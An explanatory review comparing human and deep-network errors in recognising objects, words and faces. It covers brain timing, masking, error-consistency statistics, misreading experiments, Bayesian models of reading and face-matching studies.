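# Comparing human and machine errors in object recognition

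## How people and networks recognise objects, and how their errors are compared

Object recognition is the ability to tell what a thing is by looking at it, such as seeing that an animal is a dog rather than a wolf, or that a word is "form" rather than "from". This is hard because the same chair reflects a different pattern of light into the eye whenever the viewer moves or the lighting changes. Members of one category can also look very different from each other. *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain* (Wardle and Baker, 2020) gives the example of a Great Dane and a Chihuahua. People still name most things correctly in well under a second. Deep neural networks, computer programs that learn from large numbers of examples to name or describe what an image shows, can now do the same, and the best match or beat human accuracy on standard collections of photographs.

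People and networks both make mistakes, and researchers compare these mistakes for two reasons. Engineers want to know whether a person's score is a sensible standard for a machine. Vision scientists want to know whether a network that names objects as well as a person does so in a similar way, because then it could serve as a model of the brain. Researchers learn more from mistakes than from correct answers, because a picture of a clock has one correct label and many wrong ones. Two systems may be equally accurate, fail on the same images, or fail for the same reason, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

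### From the eye to inferior temporal cortex

The retina turns light into electrical signals, which pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay deep in the brain, to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head. From there they travel through areas V2 and V4 to inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the brain's main pathway for recognising objects. Neurons along this pathway respond to increasingly complex things, from simple line segments in V1 to whole objects and faces at the front of IT, according to *Computational modeling of the neural representation of object shape*. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* reports that IT neurons stay selective for an object's identity when its position, size, pose or background changes. Much of this knowledge comes from monkeys. In people, researchers usually measure two regions that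 roughly correspond to IT, ventral temporal cortex and lateral occipital cortex.

The table below gives approximate times for each step, counted from the moment the image appears. The LGN figure is an estimate for people cited in *High-gamma oscillations precede visual steady-state responses*. The times of the first signals in V1 come from Tapia and Beck's (2014) review of human recordings, *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking*, and those in IT come from Cauchoix and Crouzet's (2013) review, *How plausible is a subcortical account of rapid visual recognition?* The peak times are from *Characterizing Spatiotemporal Population Receptive Fields in Human Visual Cortex with fMRI*, which used brain scans and a model of the response to estimate when activity in each human area is strongest.

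| Stage | First signals | Strongest response |
|---|---|---|
| LGN | about 42 ms | – |
| V1 | 55–70 ms | 50–110 ms |
| V2 | – | 50–120 ms |
| V4 | – | 70–170 ms |
| Ventral occipital cortex, beyond V4 | – | 80–200 ms |
| IT | 70–100 ms in monkeys; about 100 ms in the corresponding human cortex | – |

These numbers do not form a single timetable, because the methods differ and so do the events they time: the first trace of a signal, its peak, or the whole period in which an area is active. Eickhoff, Hillebrand and colleagues (2026), in *Non-invasive mapping of the temporal processing hierarchy in the human visual cortex*, timed the whole period. They scanned five people to map their visual areas, then recorded the magnetic fields of the same brains millisecond by millisecond and worked out how much each area contributed at each moment. The middle half of V1's contribution fell between 89 and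 199 ms, and that of the later areas between 151 and 258 ms. V1 is therefore still active after the later areas have started, and Eickhoff and colleagues reject the idea that one area finishes before the next begins. The shapes they showed were plain bars and circles, and richer images might shift the balance of activity towards later areas.

Cauchoix and Crouzet argue that the timing of brain responses is evidence against a proposed shortcut that bypasses the cortex and carries threatening sights to the amygdala, a structure involved in fear. Electrodes in human patients recorded the amygdala's earliest responses to emotional pictures at 200 ms or later, about 100 ms after the visual cortex had begun to distinguish object categories.

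### One pass, or several

By about 100 ms, a signal can have travelled the whole route once. In feedforward processing, signals make a single pass from input to output, with nothing sent back. In recurrent processing, later stages send signals back to earlier ones, or a stage works on its own output again.

Cauchoix and Crouzet cite experiments in which people moved their eyes towards a face or an animal within 100 to 120 ms of its appearance, and others in which people reported an animal in a scene in as little as 250 ms. These speeds leave little time for signals to go back and forth, and several researchers have concluded that a single feedforward pass may be enough for basic recognition. A common rule of thumb assigns activity before 100 ms to the feedforward pass and later activity to feedback, but Tapia and Beck note that neighbouring areas, and neurons within one area, can exchange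 signals before 100 ms.

Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, tried to separate the two kinds of processing. They showed people 24 everyday objects and followed each with a rapid sequence of meaningless textures, after either 17 ms or 600 ms. The early textures should cut recurrent processing short, while the late ones should leave it time to run. In a two-choice test, people were about 79% correct with the early textures and 88% with the late ones. The researchers also trained a classifier, a simple statistical program, to identify from the brain's electrical activity which object a person was looking at. It did equally well in both conditions up to about 100 ms, then did worse when the textures came early. From 120 ms, a classifier trained on one condition transferred poorly to the other, so the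 activity differed in pattern as well as strength. Combining these recordings with brain scans, Xie and colleagues date the effects of recurrence to about 100 ms in early visual cortex and to two later phases, around 175 and 300 ms, in lateral occipital cortex.

### How a mask cuts processing short

The textures in that experiment are backward masks, patterns shown straight after an image to cut short the brain's processing of it. Without a mask, the brain keeps processing the image after it has left the screen, so a 20 ms flash may get several hundred milliseconds of processing.

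The usual explanation is that the mask's signals arrive while later areas are still sending information about the image back to earlier ones, and disrupt that exchange. Recordings from single neurons in V1 fit this well. In the work Tapia and Beck review, masks left the first burst of activity largely intact and suppressed the activity after about 100 ms. Electrical recordings from people showed a similar pattern. When a mask hid the target, the first 110 ms of the response to the target survived, but two later waves of activity disappeared.

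*Beyond core object recognition* lists two explanations of masking besides disrupted feedback. In one, the mask travels through a fast channel and overtakes the image, which travels through a slow one, so the interference is entirely feedforward. In the other, neurons responding to the mask inhibit their neighbours at each level. These alternatives matter for studies like that of Xie and colleagues, because a difference between early and late masks isolates recurrent processing only if the mask leaves the feedforward pass intact.

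Masks can also fail. A mask that covers the same part of the visual field as the image may simply blend with it in the retina and early cortex, and how well it blends depends on how alike the two are. Faces make the best masks for faces, and scenes for scenes, while plain noise may have little effect on either. Tapia and Beck therefore warn that recognising a natural scene despite a brief view and a mask does not strictly rule out recurrent processing, because the mask may have been weak. A mask's effect also depends on how hard the image is to recognise. In *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, a mask significantly lowered accuracy on the harder kinds of altered image, where people averaged under 90% correct, but had no significant effect on the easier ones.

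### Little time to look and little time to answer

Experimenters can put people under time pressure by limiting how long they see an image or how long they have to answer. To limit viewing, they shorten the presentation time, the time an image stays on the screen, usually with a mask. A driver is in a similar position when a lorry hides a road sign after an instant, leaving plenty of time to think about what it said. To limit answering time, experimenters set a deadline, much as a driver may have a sign in full view but only half a second in which to brake.

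The time for which an image is shown limits how much information the viewer takes in, but it does not measure how long recognition takes. *Four common conceptual fallacies in mapping the time course of recognition* (VanRullen, 2011) explains that people who can recognise an image shown for 20 ms may need much longer to process it. People can detect a face in a stream of 72 images a second, or about 14 ms per image, although at 14 ms the signal has not yet left the retina. This is possible because vision can process several images at once, much as a factory can turn out one car a minute by working on many cars together, although each takes far longer to build. VanRullen compares presentation time to the shutter of a camera. A short exposure gives a poorer picture, in which a computer may fail to find a face, but it does not change how fast the computer works. So if one task needs a 50 ms view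 and another needs 100 ms, the second may need more information but no more processing time.

Response time includes everything from the arrival of light to the movement of a finger, so it can only set an upper limit on how long recognition took. When people choose when to answer, they also take longer over harder images, so the effect of time on accuracy is hard to separate from the effect of difficulty. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2022) avoided this in *SATBench* by telling people when to answer. Each image stayed on the screen until the person responded, and a beep 500, 900, 1,100, 1,300 or 1,500 ms after it appeared signalled when to click one of 16 category buttons. Among 148 people, accuracy rose steadily with the time allowed, from near chance to about 75%.

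People probably saw the objects, even though their accuracy was near chance after half a second in full view. Finding the right one of 16 buttons and moving a mouse to it takes most of 500 ms, and the researchers timed the beep to push accuracy down to chance. A deadline can also change how much evidence people wait for. In *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, 21 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. A heavy penalty for answers later than 1.4 seconds cut their median response time from 1.19 to 0.70 seconds and their accuracy from 86.8% to 77.8%. The task involved no objects, so haste can reduce accuracy outside object recognition too.

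Some experiments use both a mask and a response deadline. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026), in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, showed images for between 8.3 and 267 ms, followed each with a 200 ms mask, and gave participants 800 ms from the image's disappearance to tap an answer on a touchscreen. The median answer came 694 ms after the image appeared. Tapping a highlighted button, with nothing to recognise, took a median of 367 ms, which leaves about 300 ms for recognition and decision. Signals need about 100 ms of that to reach IT, so at most about 200 ms remain for recurrent processing. The recurrent effects that Xie and colleagues timed at 100, 175 and 300 ms would more or less fit within that time, so in such an experiment recurrence is suppressed mainly by the mask and only a little by the deadline.

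### The networks

A neural network is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program repeatedly gives the network an image, compares the output with the correct answer and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The most common training set in this field is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually used in a version with 1,000 categories. After training, the numbers stay fixed, and the network calculates a probability for every category from each new image.

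Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image, layer after layer. A filter in an early layer might respond to an edge at a certain angle wherever it occurs, and later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones into more complex features. The design borrows from biology, since a V1 neuron also responds to a small patch of the visual field. AlexNet, the 2012 network that made the approach popular, and the later ResNet-50 are the ones most often compared with people. Most convolutional networks are purely feedforward, but researchers have built recurrent versions.

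Vision transformers cut an image into patches and relate them to one another using attention, a method first developed for text. Attention lets any patch directly influence any other, even in the first layers, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood. Klein and colleagues note that this design lacks the structural similarity to the brain that early convolutional networks had.

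Vision-language models learn from images together with text. In CLIP, for example, one network turns an image into a list of numbers and another does the same for a caption, and training brings the lists for matching pairs close together. Klein and colleagues tested a version trained on 400 million pairs from the internet. To name an object with CLIP, a researcher compares the image with captions such as "An image of a dog" and takes the closest. Other vision-language models pass the image's numbers to a language model, which writes an answer to a question about the picture. The term "vision-language model" describes how a system learned and what it can take in, so a model of this kind can also contain a convolutional network or a vision transformer, as the image half of CLIP can.

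People can't keep a network's 1,000 categories in mind during an experiment, so researchers usually offer them 8 or 16 broad ones, such as dog or boat, and average the network's probabilities for all the breeds of dog or kinds of boat. Time is harder to match because an ordinary network runs once through its layers and has no presentation time. Experimenters therefore compare its single fixed answer with human answers at several durations. Subramanian and colleagues instead used networks that can stop early or run for extra cycles, and treated the amount of computation as the equivalent of time.

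### Accuracy, missed images and wrong answers

The simplest comparison is accuracy, the share of images that each observer names correctly. It is also the weakest, because two observers who each score 90% may have no mistakes in common. Headlines about "human-level" vision are normally based on accuracy alone.

A second comparison is of which images each observer misses, and a third is of which wrong answers they give. Neither result determines the other, though people often confuse the two. Suppose that two observers look at 100 photographs of dogs and each calls ten of them cats. Their confusion patterns, meaning which wrong answers they give for which objects and how often, are identical, but they may have missed entirely different photographs. Two observers could also miss the same ten photographs and have different confusion patterns, if one always answered "cat" and the other "chair".

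Wardle and Baker describe an experiment in which people, macaque monkeys and several networks identified 24 kinds of object on unrelated backgrounds. All of them tended to confuse the same pairs of objects, but the networks' errors on individual images differed from people's. Whether the networks seemed humanlike therefore depended on whether errors were compared by object pair or by image.

### Measuring shared mistakes

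Counting the images that two observers both miss is not enough, because some overlap will occur by luck. Two very accurate observers will also agree on most images simply because both are nearly always right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, dealt with this by adapting Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 that social scientists and doctors use to check whether two raters agree. They call the result error consistency, written κ:

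κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. The expected share, p_e, is what chance alone would produce if the two made their mistakes independently. With accuracies p₁ and p₂, it is the probability that both are right plus the probability that both are wrong:

p_e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The statistic κ is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A value of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means complete agreement. Negative values mean that the observers tend to miss different images.

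In a hypothetical example, two observers, A and B, name the objects in the same 1,000 images. Each is 90% correct, so each gets 100 images wrong, and there are 40 images that both get wrong.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 840 | 60 |
| A wrong | 60 | 40 |

Both are right on 840 images and both wrong on 40, so p_o = 880/1,000 = 0.88. By chance, both would be right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so p_e = 0.82. Then κ = (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.06/0.18, or about 0.33.

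Two unrelated observers with the same accuracy would agree on 82% of images by chance, so the observed agreement of 88% is only 6 points higher. They would share 10 missed images by chance and 100 if they agreed completely. They share 40, a third of the way from 10 to 100, so κ = 0.33. The correction depends heavily on accuracy. If both observers had been right only 60% of the time, p_e would have been 0.52, and the same 88% agreement would have given κ = 0.75.

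The measure records only whether each answer was right or wrong, not which wrong answer an observer gave. It also requires both observers to judge the same images, and it becomes unstable when they make very few mistakes.

### Shared errors and shared causes

Even if a network and a person miss the same images, they may work in different ways. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list by different procedures but always produce identical output, so nobody could tell them apart from the sorted lists. Klein and colleagues borrow a similar example, in which a digital watch predicts an analogue watch very well without sharing any of its workings.

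People and networks can also make the same errors for different reasons when an image is unclear or its label is wrong. The object may be too small or too dark for any observer to recognise, or the label may be incorrect. Klein and colleagues re-examined unaltered ImageNet photographs from earlier experiments and found 788 that at least one person had misclassified. At least 74 of those had ambiguous labels or similar faults. If a person and a network both give a sensible answer to a mislabelled picture, both count as wrong, and κ rises.

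A κ near zero is better evidence that two systems use different methods than a high κ is that they use the same one, because systems with the same method should find the same images hard. In this sense, Geirhos and colleagues call shared errors necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. Klein and colleagues point out that shared errors are necessary only if the images differ in difficulty. If all the images are equally hard and mistakes come from random lapses, two observers using the same method will err on different images.

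To find out what causes errors, researchers must change something and see whether the errors of both people and networks change with it. Wardle and Baker describe a test that uses a picture of a tabby cat with the skin of an elephant. An ordinary photograph of a cat cannot show whether an observer relies on the outline or the fur, because both lead to the right answer. People call the altered picture a "cat", while ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, labelled it "Indian elephant". After researchers retrained the same kind of network on images whose texture did not indicate the category, its answers became more like people's.

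## Experiments on misreading words and signs at speed

Printed words suit the study of errors better than most objects do, because researchers can measure exactly how alike two words look and count how often each one appears in print. They can use this information to predict which wrong answer a hurried reader will give, and then test the prediction. Psychologists mostly use two methods. In one, they flash a word for a fraction of a second and ask what it was, which resembles a glance at a road sign. In the other, people read whole sentences at their own pace while a camera tracks their eyes. This is closer to ordinary reading, and people misread words here too, even without a time limit.

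### Letters in words and letters alone

In an experiment published in 1969, Gerald Reicher found that people identified a briefly flashed letter about 8 percentage points more often when it was part of a four-letter word than when it appeared alone. This suggests that people don't recognise a word one letter at a time, because if they did, a letter should be at least as easy to identify alone as with three others.

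Reicher's design rules out the obvious explanation, that people who make out most of a word guess the rest. After WORD flashes, a mask covers it and two letters appear, D and K. Both complete a word, so having seen WOR doesn't help people choose between them.

*Processes in Word Recognition* (Wheeler, 1970) tested several alternative explanations for why people identify letters better in words than alone, and none fully accounted for the effect. The 36 participants saw each display just long enough to be right about 75% of the time. They identified 76.1% of letters in words and 66.1% of letters alone. The differing letter could be in any position (READ against HEAD, ROAD, REND and REAL), and Wheeler also showed the alternatives, so that a preference for more common words would hurt as often as it helped. Delaying the choices by a second or two, in case reading them disturbed the memory of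 a single letter more than that of a word, reduced the gap to 8 points. Greater familiarity with words than with lone letters did not seem to explain the gap either, because people identified A and I, which are common words themselves, less often alone (65.6%) than inside longer words (79.3%).

The advantage of words over single letters depends on the display, however. Bjork and Estes (1973) found that people did substantially better with letters alone under easier viewing conditions. *Letters, Words, Sentences, and Reading* (Grainger, 2024) describes a later experiment in which the difference disappeared when the masking was made comparable for single letters and words. Some of the original advantage may therefore have come from masks that hid a single letter more thoroughly than a word.

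Comparisons between words and other strings of letters are more reliable. According to Grainger, people identify the B in TABLE slightly more often than the B in the invented word PABLE, and the B in PABLE much more often than the B in PFBGT. Most of the benefit seems to come from familiar combinations of letters, and a little more comes from the string being a real word. Some of it also comes from misreading, as when a person mistakes PABLE for TABLE and correctly infers that the middle letter is B. Jordan, Akkaya and colleagues (2024), in *The Reicher-Wheeler paradigm in word recognition research*, complain that recent publications often misdescribe this test, whose main merit is suppressing guesswork.

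### Letters in the wrong place

People who glance at the phrase "Psychment Departology" often read it as the name of a university department. In *Letter Migration in Word Perception*, Mozer (1983) studied such errors with pairs of ordinary words. Twenty-four students saw two words side by side, such as LINE and LACE, for an average of about 350 ms. A mask followed for 200 ms, and then a bar showed which word to report. Mozer adjusted the viewing time so that each person made errors on roughly 30% of trials.

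When Mozer showed people pairs of words such as LINE and LACE, 13.7% of trials produced an answer containing a letter from the neighbouring word, for example LANE or LICE instead of LINE. To estimate how many of these errors were guesses, Mozer also showed LINE next to LOVE and counted how often people still gave answers like LANE, with a letter from the absent word LACE. That happened on 5.6% of trials, which leaves about 8.1% in which a letter had migrated from one word to the other. People were often surprised to learn of these errors, because they distinctly remembered seeing the word they had reported.

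Letters migrated between words about twice as often when the words stood 2.5 letter widths apart (10.7%) as when they stood six apart (5.5%). A migrating letter usually stayed in its original word too. When students had to report both words, 10.7% of their responses contained a copied letter, as when LINE and LACE become LICE and LACE. Only 0.9% contained an exchange, as when they become LICE and LANE.

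In Mozer's third experiment, students saw pairs of words with no letters in common, such as CAPE and MONK. The O of MONK could turn CAPE into COPE just as the O of CONE could, yet migrations fell to between 1% and 2%, too few to distinguish from none. If migration depends on the other letters in the two words, the error probably arises while people are recognising whole words, rather than from single letters briefly floating free and landing in the wrong word. The displays lasted 350 ms, long enough for the eyes to move from one word to the other, so they were not strictly single glances.

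A widely shared internet message from the early 2000s claimed that Cambridge research had found words with jumbled letters easy to read. No such research existed, so Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) tested the claim in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*. Thirty students read 80 sentences in which about 40% of the words had two letters swapped.

| Position of the swap | Example | Words read per minute |
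|---|---|---|
| No swap | solve the problem | 255 |
| Inside the word | slove the probelm | 227 |
| End of the word | sloev the problme | 189 |
| Beginning of the word | oslve the rpoblem | 163 |

The students answered questions about the sentences accurately, though half said they had not understood a few words. Replacing letters slows reading far more than swapping them. In a 1975 experiment that Rayner and colleagues recall, reading time doubled when lookalike letters replaced the middle of a word ("pncblem") and quadrupled when unlike letters replaced its beginning ("fyoblem"). Readers evidently need the right letters but tolerate some disorder among them, which is why they can mistake "trail" for "trial".

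### Rare words read as common lookalikes

*Word Misperception, the Neighbor Frequency Effect, and the Role of Sentence Context* (Slattery, 2009) examines whether people also make such mistakes in normal, unhurried reading. The experiment used rare words that differ by one letter from a more common word, as "brunch" does from "branch". The lookalikes were on average about ten times as common. The experiment paired each rare word with an equally rare one that had no common lookalike, such as "buffet" for "brunch".

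In Slattery's experiment, thirty-two students read sentences such as "Due to the freezing rain, the brunch was postponed a week." The opening words also fit "branch", so a reader who mistook "brunch" for "branch" would discover the problem only at "postponed" and would probably look back. Students looked back at words like "brunch" 21.0% of the time and at control words like "buffet" 11.3% of the time. Slattery treats the difference of about ten percentage points as a minimum estimate of how often people misread the word. The first look lasted about 230 ms for both kinds of word, so readers seem not to have noticed anything odd at the time. When the sentence began "Everyone said the food at the", which rules out "branch", students looked back at words like "brunch" 8.8% of the time and at the control words 6.5% of the time.

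Readers who fixated a word like "brunch" only once before moving on came back to it 22% of the time, compared with 12.6% for those who fixated it twice. For words like "buffet" the rate was around 10% either way. This suggests that many misreadings come from moving on too soon, but the evidence is weaker than an experiment that controlled viewing time would provide, because the readers decided when to look twice.

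Readers may look back at a rare word even if they did not misread it. Harris, Rich and Rigby, in *Contextual constraint and lexical competition*, point out that in many of these sentences, the text that rules out the common lookalike comes immediately after the rare word. The reader might have noticed that two words were competing and stopped to decide between them. Harris and colleagues put neutral words between the rare word and the text that ruled out the lookalike, and found that reading could slow down before readers reached that text. They conclude that competition accounts for part of the disruption, and they expect outright misreading to occur as well. Reading aloud gives clearer evidence of misreading. In a 2016 experiment by Gregg and Inhoff that Harris and colleagues describe, people said the common lookalike instead of the rare word 6% of the time and made the reverse mistake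 1% of the time.

Word frequency does not always affect misreadings, though. *Evidence of Semantic Processing in Parafoveal Reading* reports an experiment in which people briefly saw pairs of Italian words. They failed to read the second word correctly 44% of the time. In most of these cases they gave no answer, but in 30% they gave a wrong word, such as "rosso" (red) for "sorso" (sip). Misreadings were more common when the second word was short or unrelated to the first, but equally common for rare and frequent words. Frequency did affect how often people gave no answer. Perhaps a word's rarity mainly affected whether people recognised anything, although in Slattery's sentences it also affected which word they read.

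### Short words that readers overlook

Readers can also miss a word that is there, or fail to notice that one is absent. In *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected*, Staub, Wolf and Dillon (2026) describe a method for detecting these lapses without prompting people to proofread. Readers answer a question about the content after most sentences, but after some they are asked whether anything was wrong with the sentence. They do not know in advance which question is coming.

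An early experiment of this kind gave 51 students sentences such as "Amanda jumped off the swing and landed on her feet", sometimes with a word repeated or removed.

| Change to the sentence | How often students noticed |
|---|---|
| Noun repeated ("the swing swing") | 90% |
| "The" missing ("jumped off swing") | 68% |
| "The" repeated ("the the swing") | 46% |

Readers' eyes often skip short words, but this explains only a small part of why people miss a repeated "the". Students who looked directly at both copies still missed the repetition about a third of the time, whereas those who looked at only one copy of a repeated noun noticed it about 90% of the time. Haste was not the main reason either, since slower readers were at most slightly better at noticing a repeated "the" and no better at noticing a missing one.

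Huang and Staub (2021), in *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?*, found that readers also overlook two words in the wrong order, and that their eyes then generally move as if the sentence were correct. Staub and colleagues obtained a similar result with sentences like "The editor of the magazines are reviewing the articles". Readers accepted most of these sentences and slowed down very little when they did, but their reading was clearly disrupted when they rejected one. Noticing the error and then forgiving it should have taken extra time, so the lack of any clear delay suggests that readers corrected the sentence during perception, before they were aware of a problem.

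### How long a glance a sign needs

Unlike Slattery's readers, who could look back at "brunch", drivers cannot reread a sign they have passed. Sign designers therefore want to know how short a glance can be before people stop reading reliably. Jonathan Dobres, Bryan Reimer and colleagues measured this by briefly showing people a string of letters and asking whether it was a real word. A computer shortened the display after correct answers and lengthened it after mistakes, to find roughly the shortest time at which each person could still answer accurately.

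In 2017 the group used this method to compare two typefaces from American road signs, the traditional Highway Gothic and the newer Clearview. People needed less time with Clearview in every colour combination, and older people needed more time than younger ones. People needed the least time for dark letters on a light background and the most for light letters on a dark background, with highway-sign colours in between.

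A 2014 study by the same group suggests that typeface also matters when people are doing another task. Volunteers chose items from an on-screen menu while driving in a simulator. Men spent 10.6% less time looking at the screen when the menu used a typeface with open, varied letter shapes than when it used a squarer one. Women showed a smaller difference or none.

These measurements are better for ranking typefaces than for deciding how long a driver needs to read a sign. The threshold is a presentation time, so it leaves out the time people need to process what they saw. Judging whether an isolated string is a word also differs from driving, where people looking for their exit in a list of place names already know what to expect.

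### Letter and word units that reinforce each other

In 1981 James McClelland and David Rumelhart proposed the interactive activation model to explain why letters are easier to identify in words. It has three layers of simple units, for strokes, letters and words, and each unit is more active the more evidence there is for the stroke, letter or word it represents. Suppose someone glimpses WORK and sees the first three letters clearly but the last one poorly.

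1. The strokes activate the units for W, O and R strongly, and those for K and a few similar letters weakly.
2. The letter units activate the words that contain them, so WORK and, to a lesser extent, WORD become active.
3. The word units inhibit one another, and WORK pulls ahead because it has slightly more support.
4. WORK sends activation back to its own letters, including K, which now has support from above as well as from the strokes.

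In the model, partly activated words support the letters they contain. PABLE partly activates TABLE, CABLE and FABLE, which all support A, B, L and E. PFBGT resembles no word, so its letters get almost no support, and a letter on its own gets none. If common words also start with a higher level of activity, the model can explain why readers sometimes misread "brunch" as "branch".

Gomez, Ratcliff and Perea point out in *The Overlap Model* that the original model cannot explain why readers confuse "trial" with "trail" or "beard" with "bread", because it assumes perfect knowledge of each letter's position. Grainger describes two remedies. In one, positions are slightly blurred, so a B in third place also counts as weak evidence for a B in second or fourth place. In the other, readers record the order of each pair of letters, whether or not they are adjacent. "Trial" and "trail" differ in only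 one of these pairs, the order of I and A.

In *Does the reading brain possess top-down connections from morphemes to letters?*, Mlinarič, Grainger and colleagues (2026) tested whether prefixes and suffixes help people see the letters in them, as whole words seem to. In two experiments with 100 French speakers each, participants saw invented words for 100 or 80 ms and were then asked for a particular letter. They did no better with the O in "cojuste", which begins with a real French prefix, than with the O in "sojuste", which does not. The feedback that helps people see letters may therefore come from whole words but not from their meaningful parts.

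### Crowding by neighbouring letters

Some misreadings start at the level of letters. A letter that is easy to read at the edge of vision becomes hard to read when other letters stand close to it, even though it is no less sharp. Vision scientists call this crowding. They usually explain it by saying that the visual system detects strokes and then combines them within regions that grow larger with distance from the point of gaze. A region near the point of gaze holds one letter, but a region further out holds several, so strokes from different letters get mixed up.

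A rule of thumb from Herman Bouma's 1970 work is that letters interfere with each other when the gap between them is less than about half their distance from the point of gaze. For a letter six letter widths from that point, neighbours up to three widths away can interfere. The first and last letters of a word suffer less because each has an empty space on one side. Readers see the inner letters least clearly, which may partly explain why Rayner's students found swaps inside a word the least disruptive.

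Looking longer does little to reduce crowding if the eyes stay still. Extra time helps mainly because the reader can look directly at the word, which a driver who gets only one glance may not have time to do. Crowding fits Mozer's finding that letters migrated less often between words that were farther apart, but it doesn't explain why a letter migrates to CAPE more readily from CONE than from MONK.

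### The reader as a Bayesian guesser

Dennis Norris's Bayesian Reader, published in 2006, starts from what a sensible reader ought to do with unreliable evidence. Bayes' rule says how to combine what one expected with what one sees:

odds after looking = odds before looking × strength of the evidence

In an invented example, the word on the page is "brunch", but "branch" is 50 times as common, so before a reader looks, the odds are 50 to 1 in favour of "branch". A quick glance provides evidence that favours "brunch" by 20 to 1. The odds on "branch" are now 50/20, or 2.5 to 1, which is a probability of 2.5/3.5, or 71%. If the reader looks for longer, the evidence favours "brunch" by 1,000 to 1. The odds on "branch" are then 50/1,000, or 0.05 to 1, which is a probability of about 5%.

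If the reader chooses each word in proportion to its probability, these figures are also the error rates. A reader who always picks the likelier word would be wrong after this glance and right after the longer look. That strategy produces the fewest mistakes over all the words a person reads, but a reader who uses it to read "branch" quickly and correctly will occasionally misread "brunch".

The rest of the sentence affects misreading in the same way as word frequency does. Suppose that talk of food makes "branch" 100 times less likely. The odds in favor of "branch" before looking fall from 50:1 to 0.5:1, and even the quick glance leaves only a 2.4% chance of error. Slattery found this pattern, with many more apparent misreadings when the sentence allowed the lookalike.

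Levy, Bicknell and colleagues, in *Eye movement evidence that readers maintain and act on uncertainty*, found that readers remain unsure about words they have already passed. If a later word fits badly with the word they thought they had read, but would fit with one that looks similar, they revise their belief, and this shows in their eye movements.

The theory does less well with missing and repeated words. Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi argued in 2013 that a Bayesian reader should be more likely to restore a missing word than to ignore an extra one. The students who read about Amanda and the swing instead overlooked a repeated "the" more often than a missing one. One proposed fix is to assume that readers also allow for errors made by their own eyes. Eyes often land on "the" after the brain has already identified it, so a second "the" may seem like the same word seen twice. This is plausible,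 but the theory's predictions depend heavily on which sources of error the theorist includes. Bayes' rule is compatible with the other two accounts. It describes a good way to weigh evidence, crowding limits how good the evidence is, and units that excite and inhibit each other could do the weighing.

### Whether networks misread for similar reasons

Networks trained on words develop something like a code for letter order. In 2024 Aakash Agrawal and Stanislas Dehaene took convolutional networks that could already recognise objects and retrained them to recognise written words. After retraining, some units responded to a particular letter at a particular position counted from the left or right end of the word. Rayner's work with swapped letters showed that the ends of words matter to human readers too. But a similar code doesn't prove that people and networks make similar mistakes. Testing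 that would require both to read the same difficult words.

Vision-language models mostly learn to read as a by-product of matching pictures with captions. *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models* (2025) tracked this ability during training by testing whether models given an image of a written caption could find the same caption as text. The models did badly at first, then improved suddenly after they had already become fairly good at recognising objects. They learned to match a photograph with an image of its written caption even later.

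These models read clean print almost perfectly but can fail on text that gives people little trouble. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) tested leading models on Chinese and English writing that had been cut up, recombined or overlaid but was still readable to people. The models' accuracy fell sharply in both scripts. People who misread a word usually report a real word that looks like it, whereas the models often gave unrelated or incoherent answers.

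A year later, *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) gave current models images with two texts printed on top of each other. People can separate the texts by squinting, changing focus or moving closer or further away. The models, which received a single fixed image and could do none of this, read only one text. The difference may therefore partly reflect people's ability to look again. A fairer test of whether people and models fail for the same reasons would give people one brief, masked view and check whether they also miss one of the texts, and whether it is the one the models miss.

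Written words can also cause a model to misidentify the object they are attached to. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues showed CLIP an apple, which it correctly classified as a Granny Smith with 85.6% probability. When they stuck a piece of paper reading "iPod" on the apple, CLIP classified it as an iPod with 99.7% probability. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* notes that text in images still misleads newer vision-language models. CLIP did, in a sense, read the label correctly, but it treated the word as the name of the object, perhaps because captions on the internet so often repeat the words visible in a picture.

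Written words influence people as well as CLIP, but people can usually ignore them when the question is about something else. Nobody with time to look would call an apple labelled "iPod" an iPod. In the Stroop task, people take longer to name the ink colour when the word RED is printed in blue, but they nearly always name it correctly.

Under the Bayesian account, misreading should depend on how common the wrong word is and how well it fits the sentence. None of these model tests varies those two factors. Slattery's materials would work well for testing them. If a model misread a blurred "brunch" as "branch" mainly in sentences where "branch" made sense, its error would resemble the human one and appear to have the same cause.

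## Experiments on mistaking one face for another

Most people can recognise a friend in a blurred photograph, but they often can't tell whether two sharp photographs show the same stranger. Psychologists treat these as separate tasks. People recognise a friend by drawing on memories of many meetings, with different lighting, expressions and haircuts, whereas a border officer matching a stranger to a photograph can only compare the two faces in view.

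### Friends and strangers

Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011), in *Variability in photos of the same face*, gave people 40 photographs from the internet, 20 each of two Dutch celebrities, and asked them to make one pile per person. Twenty British students who knew neither woman made between 3 and 16 piles, with a median of 7.5, even though they had no time limit. Of 20 Dutch volunteers who knew both women, nearly all sorted the photographs perfectly. The photographs were therefore good enough to identify the women, but the British students lacked experience of how much each woman's appearance varies.

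The British students rarely put both women in one pile. Most of their mistakes were false non-matches, where they judged two pictures of one person to show different people. The opposite error, a false match, is judging pictures of two people to show the same person. At a border, a false non-match delays an honest traveller, while a false match lets an impostor through. In a police search, a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest.

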